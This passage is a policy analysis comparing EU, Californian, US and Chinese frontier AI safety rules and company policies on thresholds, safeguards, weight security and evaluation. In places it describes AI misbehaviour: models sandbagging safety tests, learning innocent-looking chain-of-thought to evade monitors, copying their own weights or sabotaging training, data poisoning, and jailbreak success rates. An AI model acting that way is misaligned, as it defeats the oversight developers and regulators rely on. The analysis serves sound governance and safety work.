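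Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer. SB 53 applies that label to any company with enough revenue that has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold, and the word "most" suggests that some Claude models are above it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models are. The company would then have to publish a safety policy and follow it, but the law does not require it to apply the policy to the smaller model. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway, but a company can stop publishing reports that no law requires, and a less careful developer might never publish them.

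Outsiders had no good way of knowing this. CSIS relied on estimates by the research group Epoch AI to work out whom SB 53 covers. In May 2026, Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By that count, the law covered xAI and OpenAI but not Anthropic. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the computation behind Claude have typically been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on McCandlish's remarks, points out that the laboratories keep the real numbers secret for competitive reasons.

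The secrecy weakens the case for using computation as a threshold, since only the company can check the figure. California's yearly review of its definitions must favour tests that outsiders can verify, so it will have to address this problem almost at once. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* sets a deadline of January 1, 2027 for the first recommendations.

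McCandlish wants a lower training compute threshold. According to IT之家, Anthropic described 10²⁶ operations as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for requesting a rule likely to burden it more than its competitors, though the burden is modest because it already has to meet the same threshold in Europe.

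The gap has had practical consequences. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the first hacks by rogue AI systems, including one involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, calls that a mistake. McCandlish says the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, because they relied on the 10²⁶ threshold.

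The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the EU Code have the opposite worry, that the 10²⁵ threshold may soon cover far more than the most advanced models. In a statement at the start of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they write that they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, but that some estimates put hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold, give companies a quick way to contest it, and explore thresholds that take account of capability.

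Both complaints about a fixed compute threshold can be right. As training methods improve, a given level of ability takes less computation, so capable models fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, budgets grow and unremarkable models rise above it. Lowering the threshold would cover more capable models, but also more unremarkable ones. In the United States, the revenue test would limit how many unremarkable models are added, because hundreds of models may pass 10²⁵ operations but few of their developers earn $500 million a year. Lowering the US threshold therefore looks sensible for now, though the fix will not last if efficiency keeps improving at its recent pace.

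The basic objection to these thresholds is that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom raised it in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, warning that a law focused on the largest models could give people "a false sense of security" (quoted by CSIS). SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same number of operations as its threshold.

Kaplan's article discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in training methods. But a legal threshold based on loss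 instead of computation would miss whatever a model learns during reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at solving science problems and writing code.

### Which harms count

Once a law covers a model, the developer has to know which harms to look for. The AI Act defines systemic risk as the risk of serious and widespread damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but gives no numbers for how serious or widespread the damage must be.

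The EU Code makes this more concrete. Signatories must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

Besides assessing the four systemic risks that the EU Code specifies, signatories must search for others, using past incidents, information about similar models and anything relevant that the AI Office sends them.

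California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight.

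Summaries often leave out part of the harm threshold. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill, for instance, mentions more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the statute also counts serious injuries. New York and Illinois use the same figures. CSIS found that earlier bills had set the threshold at 100 deaths.

SB 53 excludes the risk from information that anyone can find in much the same form without an AI model. This protects a developer whose model repeats a textbook, but whether the exclusion applies is open to dispute when a model combines scattered public facts into a usable plan that is not available elsewhere.

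The words "single incident" could matter even more. Suppose an AI agent running by itself defrauds 100,000 pensioners of $15,000 each, a total of $1.5 billion. SB 53 covers theft by deception, but it does not specify whether 100,000 separate frauds count as one incident. If the agent instead spread invented scandals to swing a national election, the Californian definition would not apply, because nobody would be injured and no property would be lost. The EU Code covers the election case under harmful manipulation.

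CSIS correctly concludes that the EU regime covers more harms than any US state law, but one of its comparisons exaggerates the difference. It compares the American definition of catastrophe with the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which includes the death of one person. Companies must report serious incidents after they happen, whereas they must plan for catastrophic risks in advance. The American definition should instead be compared with the AI Act's category of systemic risk, which is still broader but would not normally include a single accidental death.

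Some companies set much higher harm thresholds than the state laws do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A disaster that killed 200 people would fall far short of that threshold but would still be a catastrophe under SB 53. A large developer therefore cannot comply with the state laws simply by reusing a policy built around the biggest disasters.

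Chinese documents tend to list the most risks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework is a non-binding document from a national standards committee that works under the country's internet regulator. Version 2.0, from September 2025, covers risks from the technology itself, such as flawed algorithms and poisoned data, and risks that its use poses online, in the physical world and to people's thinking. It also covers wider effects on jobs, natural resources, education and ethics. The risks listed include the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons and the possibility that AI escapes human control. The committee proposes to grade risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, but sets no threshold for casualties or damage.

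The World Internet Conference report by Qiao and colleagues also has a wide scope because it covers robots, and therefore accidents that machines cause in the physical world. It does not quantify the harms for which it recommends rollback and shutdown.

A long list of harms makes a developer less likely to overlook one. It is less useful for deciding what should delay a release, because it puts lost jobs beside a new pandemic, and the two call for different responses. The American definition is clearer on that decision for a few disasters but doesn't cover other harms. The European, American and Chinese texts all include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so they differ mostly on which other harms to add.

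### How a capability threshold works

Almost any capable model could contribute a little to one of these harms, so a developer needs a capability threshold to separate a small contribution from a serious one.

The EU Code has the most detailed rules for writing a capability threshold. Under Measure 4.1, signatories must divide each of the four specified risks into tiers based on what a model can do. They may also consider what the model tends to do, or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Signatories may use other kinds of criteria only for risks outside the four. They must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, justify that method, and leave a safety margin.

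The company with the biology model might define three tiers: a model that explains textbook biology, one that makes a novice much better at producing a known pathogen, and one that helps an expert design a new pathogen. If the company's latest model reaches the middle tier, its safety policy must already describe the safeguards that tier requires. If a later model reaches the highest tier, the company must add another tier above it.

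The company must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability, such as a 60 percent chance within 18 months. Such forecasts will often be wrong, but they are useful because some safeguards take a long time to build. For example, a company needs to start protecting its weights against skilled thieves before it trains a dangerous model.

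The demand for measurable tiers is hard to meet, as Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 showed in May 2025. Anthropic asked people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those with the model scored 63 percent, about two and a half times as much. The threshold in Anthropic's policy was whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training. The ratio alone cannot show whether the model met that threshold, because someone must first decide what ratio is significant and how well a written plan predicts success in a laboratory. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied its stricter protections as a precaution.

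SB 53 is much less demanding than the EU Code. A large developer must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and it may use several tiers. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company may therefore set its first threshold as high as it likes and raise it later. Under the EU Code, it would have to justify that choice and give the AI Office its unredacted policy within five business days of confirming it.

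California may close this gap. In November 2026, a state report proposed that the government, rather than companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. It also proposed a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), presents both as recommendations, so the legislature would still have to act on them. Such a cap would be a capability threshold set by a public authority, which none of the three state laws contains.

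### One model, four safety policies

For now, small differences in how companies word their thresholds can change whether safeguards are required. The table compares how four companies' 2025 policies described the point at which a model's help with biological weapons becomes serious. Anthropic has since revised its policy, including its promise to halt.

| Policy | Who receives the help | What the help makes possible |
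|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 ("High") | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 ("CBRN-3") | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 ("CBRN uplift 1") | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
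| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Anyone seeking such a weapon, with the risk then graded from low to critical | Developing and deploying a weapon |

Suppose the biology model can coach a recent graduate through growing a known pathogen, but gives poor advice on how to spread it. The model probably meets OpenAI's threshold, because the graduate can now create a known threat. Anthropic could argue that the model does not meet its threshold as worded, because the graduate also needs help deploying the weapon. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much harm to expect, which depends on how often people who grow a pathogen manage to release it. The same test results could therefore lead one company to strengthen its safeguards while another debates whether it has to.

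The companies also differ on what they compare the model with. OpenAI measured the help against the tools available in 2021. Microsoft considered how much a model adds to the tools and information available now, including models that anyone can download. If several downloadable models already coach graduates nearly as well as a new model, the new model adds very little to what is available today, but it is still a large step up from 2021 and needs strong safeguards by that measure.

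The case for a moving baseline is that if people can already get the same help elsewhere, restricting one more model may prevent few attacks while denying useful help to legitimate researchers. But a moving baseline also lets every developer justify its model by pointing to the others, so the total danger could rise a long way without any single model crossing the threshold. The fixed baseline seems safer for a threshold meant to trigger precautions, because no company can lower its own obligations by waiting for a rival to release something first.

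The companies' decisions in 2025 suggest that their labels are not interchangeable. In May, Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having reached "High" in biology, also as a precaution. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early warning level, which it sets below the actual threshold. Differences in the three models' abilities may explain part of the contrast, but a reader could not tell from the labels alone which model was the most dangerous.

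Companies also choose different harms to track. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own in September 2025. OpenAI has also signed the EU Code, which requires it to define risk tiers for manipulation. A company can therefore have a threshold in Europe for a risk that its own policy doesn't track.

### Red lines and yellow lines in Shanghai

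The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025, offers thresholds that any developer could use. Its red lines mark risks that nobody should accept, and its yellow lines are early warnings. Under the framework, a developer can release a model that is below the yellow line with routine monitoring. If the model is between the lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who gets access. If it is above the red line, the developer should suspend development, release or both. To decide where a model falls, evaluators consider where it will operate, who or what might cause the harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible.

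Shanghai AI Laboratory then tested a range of recent models from different companies against the same lines, unlike a company that assesses only its own products against its own policy. None of the models crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for deception or for copying themselves. For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone.

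These models date from mid-2025, and the strongest systems of late 2026 are far more capable, so the results are a poor guide to where today's models would fall. They show that one set of lines can be applied to models from competing companies, but the lines have no official force. When the evidence was unclear, the researchers could say only that they couldn't rule the danger out, the same difficulty Anthropic had with its biology trial.

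## Which safeguards the frameworks ask for

A developer must strengthen a model's safeguards when the model crosses a capability threshold, or when the developer cannot show that it hasn't. Most frameworks let the developer choose the safeguards. Measure 5.1 of the EU Code, in the text the European Commission published, requires safeguards that are "appropriate", robust enough against people trying to defeat them, and suited to how the developer releases the model. It also gives the fullest list of examples, eight in all, none compulsory.

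Four of the examples are common practice: filtering training data, training the model to refuse, screening inputs and outputs, and opening access in stages. The other four are tools that help outsiders reduce the risk, techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, ways to identify and monitor AI agents, and a catch-all category for new methods. Some of these are closer to research goals than to products. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues found that mathematical proofs of a model's safety do not yet scale to large models.

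The EU Code deals with theft of the weights in a separate commitment, which has much stricter wording.

### How the safeguards work

The company with the biology model could have started before training, by removing dangerous material from the training text. A model trained on little text about making viruses more dangerous can reveal less, even to someone who gets past every other protection. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering works better for keeping out broad fields of knowledge than for preventing narrow behaviours. It is expensive and error-prone because the datasets are enormous and multilingual, and because the same virology paper can help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist.

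Refusal training comes later and uses a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the company trains the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. If the raters rate a polite refusal above instructions for making a pathogen, the model learns to refuse, although it still has the knowledge. The method also passes on the raters' mistakes. For example, some models learn to flatter users because people like being agreed with.

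Developers then attack their own model and train it to resist the attacks that worked. Nearly all leading developers use this technique, called adversarial training. But they need an example of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers with new ideas tend to be ahead. Another technique, called unlearning, uses further training to suppress a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. Bengio and colleagues report that current versions are fragile and can damage the model's other abilities.

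Screening uses a filter outside the main model, usually a smaller AI model called a classifier. The company can update the filter without retraining the main model. However, the filter uses extra computing power, and a cautious one blocks some harmless questions from students and doctors.

A classifier can also read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before answering. This sometimes exposes a harmful plan that isn't apparent from the final answer. However, if the company trains the model on the classifier's results, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and still misbehave. Developers therefore have to choose between monitoring the chain of thought for signs of harm and using it in training.

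Vetting reduces the number of people who can try to misuse a model. The company can start with a small group and admit more people as it learns how the first users behave. Vetting mainly disadvantages legitimate researchers without a well-known employer, who may wait longer for access or never get it.

Monitoring covers a user's behaviour over time. A question about growing bacteria is usually innocent, but a month of questions from one account may form a pattern that no classifier would detect in a single exchange. The company can then close the account, keep the records or contact the police. Monitoring intrudes on privacy, and Bengio and colleagues warn that enforcement can shut out people doing useful safety research.

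These measures mostly guard against human misuse. To limit what an AI agent might do by itself, developers can run it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that restricts what it can reach, or require a person to approve its actions. A sandboxed agent can't do tasks that need access to the outside world. Human approval is slow, and people tend to trust automated systems more than they should.

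### What each framework includes

The table compares what five sources say about the main safeguards. The company column gives examples from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve policies as they stood in December 2025. These examples are not a full count, and some companies have since revised their policies. In the table, SB 53 also represents the New York and Illinois laws. The American guidance is a draft from NIST, the US government's standards agency.

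| Safeguard | EU Code | Company policies | SB 53 | NIST draft | China's interim measures and labelling rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Example | Amazon | Not mentioned | Example | Lawful sources and better data quality |
| Training the model to refuse | Example | Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon | Not mentioned | Example | Further training after illegal output |
| Screening inputs and outputs | Example | Amazon, Cohere | Not mentioned | Example | Blocking and removing illegal content |
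| Vetting users, opening access in stages | Example | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | Not mentioned | Example | Not mentioned |
| Monitoring use | Example | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | Only the response to safety incidents | Recommended | Action against users who break the law |
| Protecting the weights | Required, with a detailed list | 11 of 12 policies | Developer must describe its practices | Recommended where theft would add to the risk | Not mentioned |
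| Protections outside the model | Example: tools for others to use | Not a common element | Not mentioned | Example: screening orders for DNA | Not mentioned |
| Labelling AI-generated content | Not in Measure 5.1 | Not a common element | Not mentioned | Not in its list of examples | Required |

The SB 53 column is nearly empty because the law requires a large developer to follow its own published policy instead of naming safeguards. If the company with the biology model relied on refusal training alone, said so in its policy and followed that policy, it would be hard to show that it had broken this part of the law. Under the EU Code, the AI Office could object that refusal training alone is not appropriate for a model that can guide a novice through growing a pathogen.

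CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, found the AI Act relatively vague on how developers should reduce risk, so the Act alone would give the AI Office less specific text to cite. CSET judged that the EU Code went far beyond industry practice at the time. Signatories to the Code must tell the AI Office which safeguards they have used, how those safeguards satisfy Measure 5.1 and where they fall short.

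According to CSET, signatories have to publish only summaries of this, and only under limited conditions. California requires less but makes more of it public, because companies must post their safety policies on their websites. Outside researchers may therefore learn more under California's weaker law about how a company protects a model.

The declarations contain almost no safeguards in this sense. The Hiroshima code is an exception, because it asks developers to secure their weights. Bletchley's signatories asked mainly for testing, which reveals a danger but lowers the risk only if somebody acts on the result. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, does count evaluation before release among the five safeguards now in use, on the grounds that the results inform the conditions of release and the design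 of the other safeguards.

### The American draft and the Chinese rules

The NIST draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is voluntary. It comes closest to the EU Code's list but goes further in some places. Developers could log their own employees' use of a dangerous model, or require two people to be present for access. They could also work with scientists to improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders, so that someone who knew how to make a pathogen still could not buy the materials. The draft also counts delaying a model's development as a safeguard.

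NIST doesn't seem to have finished these guidelines. It released this second draft in January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented on the first, and took further comments until March 15. *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's online tracker of technology rules, still listed the draft as under review in December 2025. By June 2026, NIST had issued two papers with higher numbers in the same series, but there was no sign of a final version of this one.

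NIST has partly shifted its attention to AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which it published with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include technical controls, monitoring for unexpected activity, and checks that the monitors work. The guidance deals mainly with agents that take significant actions nobody asked for, so it supplements the misuse draft.

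China's rules use some of the same tools for a different purpose. The interim measures on generative AI require providers to use lawful sources of training data, stop illegal content when they find it, correct the model through further training, and act against users who break the law. Separate labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata.

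A provider could also use the filters it built for these rules to block questions about weapons. The labels are less relevant to catastrophic risk. They can help people recognise a forged video, but someone who privately asks for help with a pathogen has no reason to publish the answer. Bengio and colleagues add that people can forge or remove such marks. Labelling would be more useful against the manipulation of large populations.

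### Protecting the weights

Most of the safeguards above work only while the company controls the model. If someone steals the weights, only the filtering of training data is likely to keep much of its effect.

This may be why weight security has the widest support of any safeguard. It is the only technical safeguard that SB 53 singles out. The law requires a large developer to describe the "cybersecurity practices" that protect its unreleased weights from being changed or transferred by insiders or outsiders. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, only the one from Naver, a South Korean internet company, has no section on weight security.

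The EU Code treats this safeguard more strictly than those in Measure 5.1. A signatory first sets a security goal, which names the attackers it means to keep out. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, and disloyal insiders. It then has to adopt a long list of protections, or replace any it leaves out with something that achieves the same objective. The European Commission's text includes:

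- a register of every device and location that holds the weights;
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit;
- access only for approved people and software, with a check of the approvals at least every six months;
- background checks on staff who could reach the weights;
- regular attack exercises, and outside security reviews where the company lacks the expertise.

The list also covers insider threats from the model itself. Signatories must guard against a model that copies its own weights out of the company or sabotages training, and the listed protections include sandboxes.

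They also have to check training data for signs of tampering. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a training set were enough to make a model misbehave when it received particular prompts. Some studies found that the number needed did not depend much on the model's size. Because 250 documents are a tiny part of a leading model's training data, a spot check could easily miss them.

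The companies' policies differ in which thieves they plan for. In the versions that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, xAI aimed to stop motivated attackers who don't work for a state. Microsoft's standard for high-risk models covered most cybercrime groups and insiders. Anthropic's stricter standard added state programmes that attack many targets with known techniques, but not those that develop new techniques for a particular victim. Meta promised protection at its most serious level only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, set its top level at resisting determined, state-backed theft.

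Google DeepMind rated its protections on a security scale from the think tank RAND. It recommended level 2 for a model that reaches its first biology threshold, and level 4 for one that could automate AI research. It said the whole industry would have to adopt level 4 together. This makes sense because a company that adopts it alone bears the cost and the delay, while a thief can still steal a similar model from a competitor.

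Strong security may also be out of reach for now. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers, and expect that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would take years. Companies lack governments' classified intelligence about who is planning to attack them. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen. This is only mildly reassuring, since a skilled thief would try to leave no trace and a company has reasons to keep quiet about a theft.

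The EU Code drops the security duty for any model less capable than one already available for download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little from stealing it. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the duty may last only about a year for a given model. The exemption makes sense if the downloadable model is better at everything, but it is riskier if a company compares general ability and overlooks that its older model is still unusually good at biology.

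### Why developers combine several safeguards

Because any of these measures can fail, developers use several at once, a strategy known as defence in depth. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but the next will often stop what gets through. The layers are training, controls on the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to resist and recover from harm.

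Combining safeguards can greatly reduce the number of dangerous requests that succeed. Suppose refusal training stops nine in ten dangerous requests to the biology model, the filter stops nine in ten of the rest, and account monitoring catches nine in ten of those that remain before the user learns anything useful. Then one request in a thousand succeeds.

This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which is often untrue. If the disguised requests that get past the model also get past the filter, the filter adds almost nothing, and one request in a hundred succeeds. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks designed to break each layer in turn can defeat several layers.

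A developer gains more from adding safeguards that work differently than from adding more of the same kind. Two classifiers trained on the same data will probably miss some of the same harmful requests. An identity check doesn't depend on how a request is worded. A laboratory supplier that screens DNA orders is even more independent, because it can stop a buyer without knowing that an AI model was involved. Most frameworks barely cover this last kind of protection, since they regulate AI developers and not other businesses.

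Several policies already promise layered safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a series of defences, each meant to catch attempts that got past the one before. xAI wanted "redundant layers of safeguards" around the steps attackers find hardest, such as certain stages of making a weapon. xAI's approach takes less effort and interferes less with users, because a company can leave general biology questions unrestricted and guard the few that matter most.

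The clearest case of layering in practice came in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out biological misuse in their tests. According to Bengio and colleagues, all three reported responding with tighter security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring.

The companies worded their biology thresholds differently but responded with much the same mix of safeguards, so they seem to agree more on what to do about a dangerous model than on how to define one. However, the evidence comes from their own accounts, which show that they added protections but not that these would have stopped a capable attacker.

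### How well safeguards hold

The U.S. AI Safety Institute called safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle" in its January 2025 draft and noted that few methods existed for testing them under real conditions. Later figures show some improvement.

The best-known figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model text meant to get around its safeguards. Developers reported that the success rate of these attacks fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found that a skilled attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. In a separate public effort to find weaknesses, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

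If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of succeeding within ten tries, and each try has the same independent chance, that chance is about 7 percent per try. A company that closed the attacker's account after two suspicious tries would cut the overall chance from 50 percent to about 13 percent, provided that the attacker couldn't open another account. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true figures would be worse. Still, monitoring and identity checks are worth having when refusal training is imperfect, because they can limit how many tries an attacker gets.

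The figures are limited evidence about catastrophic risk. They cover one kind of attack, come from the developers, and describe models that are now more than a year old. They also do not measure how often someone could get useful help with a pathogen from a product that has a separate biology filter and vetted users. An attacker who gets a model to break a minor rule has not necessarily obtained a working laboratory protocol. But a terrorist group needs to succeed only once, so a failure rate that would be excellent for a spam filter could be too high here.

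Bengio and colleagues consider content filters very effective against accidents and ordinary misuse, though still open to some attacks. They say tools that examine a model's internal computations can be an efficient way to detect deception but are not yet reliable. There is little evidence from real use for most safeguards, partly because companies vary widely in how much they disclose. A company's count of blocked requests also leaves out the dangerous ones it missed, which it has no direct way to count.

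## How good a safeguard must be and who checks it

Every safeguard fails sometimes, so somebody has to decide how much failure is tolerable, and somebody has to check that a model meets that standard. Most frameworks let the developer set the standard, but legislators and companies have fought harder over the checking.

### What counts as good enough

None of the main frameworks puts a number on how often a safeguard may fail. The EU Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". They must keep working when people try to trick the model into answering (jailbreaking) or retrain it to stop refusing. Safeguards are robust enough if the company can show that the remaining risk is acceptable by its own criteria, which it must justify.

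Company policies generally promise to reduce severe risks to an acceptable or a minimal level. Taken literally, "minimal" would be the stricter standard, but no company can mean it that way, because the surest way to minimise the risk from a model is not to build it. Under either standard, the company itself judges when it has done enough.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy for companies that want to follow the EU Code and SB 53. Its imaginary developer promises to proceed only when the risk is acceptable, and lists the safeguards it would need at each level of capability. But METR warns that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company that copied it could have a policy with all the expected parts and still have weak safeguards.

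SB 53 does not set a standard for how good a safeguard must be. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that the law makes the commitments in a company's own policy legally binding. This gives the company a reason to keep them vague. If it promised a filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous requests and the filter stopped 97 percent, the state could seek a penalty. A promise of "appropriate" filtering would be much harder to enforce.

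The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. So a company that knew its filter didn't work couldn't claim that it did.

### The safety margin

The EU Code also requires a safety margin, but none of the three state laws does. The margin has to cover later gains in ability, weak tests, and safeguards that users get around.

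The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter, highlights evidence in the *International AI Safety Report* that some models have begun to underperform during safety tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score on a biology test could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it is sandbagging. The EU Code requires testing methods that minimise this risk. It also requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it.

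Suppose the company with the biology model accepts the risk if the model less than doubles a novice's score on a planning task. In the company's tests, the model multiplies the score by 1.6, so it passes if no margin is added. But suppose that in earlier assessments the true factor turned out to be 15 percent higher than first measured, and that planned new tools will probably add another 20 percent. The realistic factor is then 1.6 × 1.15 × 1.2, or about 2.2, and the model fails even before the company allows for people who get past the filter.

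The EU Code doesn't require this kind of arithmetic or set a minimum margin. The margin only has to be "appropriate" for the risk, so a company could choose a very small one, but it would have to explain the choice to the AI Office.

### What an EU signatory must show

Signatories put that explanation in the Model Report, which they prepare for each model or group of closely related models. The most important requirements are in Measures 7.2 and 7.3 of the EU Code.

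The company first has to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the margins it used. The company with the biology model might argue that its testers needed 40 hours of expert work to get past the filter, that account monitoring would normally catch such an attempt within a day, and that few novices could manage it.

The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. For example, somebody might publish a trick that defeats the filter in minutes, or the company might give the model control of laboratory equipment. This is probably the most useful part of the report, because the company has to commit to these conditions before it has a popular product to defend. If one of them occurs, the company must update the report within a reasonable time. If the company plans a change to the model that would undermine the justification,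 it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

The company also has to explain how it decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators or anyone else influenced the decision.

Measure 7.3 requires the company to provide all test results that matter for understanding the risks, and to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. For each relevant test, the company must include at least five randomly chosen samples of testers' inputs and the model's responses. The AI Office can ask for more. Random samples are harder to make look better than they are than a summary is, but five are too few to reveal a rare failure. If the filter failed in one case in a hundred, five samples would include no failures about 95 percent of the time.

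Finally, the company has to describe each safeguard, how it meets the robustness standard, and its limitations. The EU Code gives one example of a limitation: training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to spot. The biology company might have to disclose that its filter works less well in languages other than English, or that its identity checks cannot detect a researcher who lends an account to someone else.

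How thoroughly a company must test a safeguard depends on how much the company relies on it to argue that the risk is acceptable. If the model couldn't help a novice even with every protection switched off, the company can test a filter lightly. If the filter is the main basis for the argument, the company must attack it thoroughly, using at least state-of-the-art techniques, and estimate how likely it is to become less effective.

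The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. However, it can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full version, including the detailed test results, up to 15 business days later, as long as the company sends an interim report with the justification straight away. For its most capable models, the company must then send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

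These reports are only a check if qualified people read them. In a statement published with the EU Code, its chairs and vice-chairs recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also wanted the European Commission to make its recruitment more like that of the UK's AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff well above normal government rates and approaches them directly.

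The state laws require much less. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable or name the conditions that would change its mind.

### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators to test the model in addition to the company's own staff. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. They also need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models, and proper information security.

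The company has to give them adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's chain of thought and to a version with as few safeguards as possible. The EU Code gives twenty business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. A company could allow less time, but would have to defend the choice if the AI Office asked.

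The first of two exemptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. This mostly exempts minor updates and smaller models. But the earlier model may never have gone through the full assessment, because for this comparison the EU Code accepts models that were on the market before its publication in July 2025, provided there is no other reason to think their risks are unacceptable.

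The second exemption applies if the company looks early for qualified evaluators and finds none. A public call that stays open for 20 business days counts as a reasonable search. If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, and justify the missing evaluation in its Model Report. A company that wanted to avoid outside evaluation could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept, so the AI Office must examine failed searches closely to prevent abuse of the exemption.

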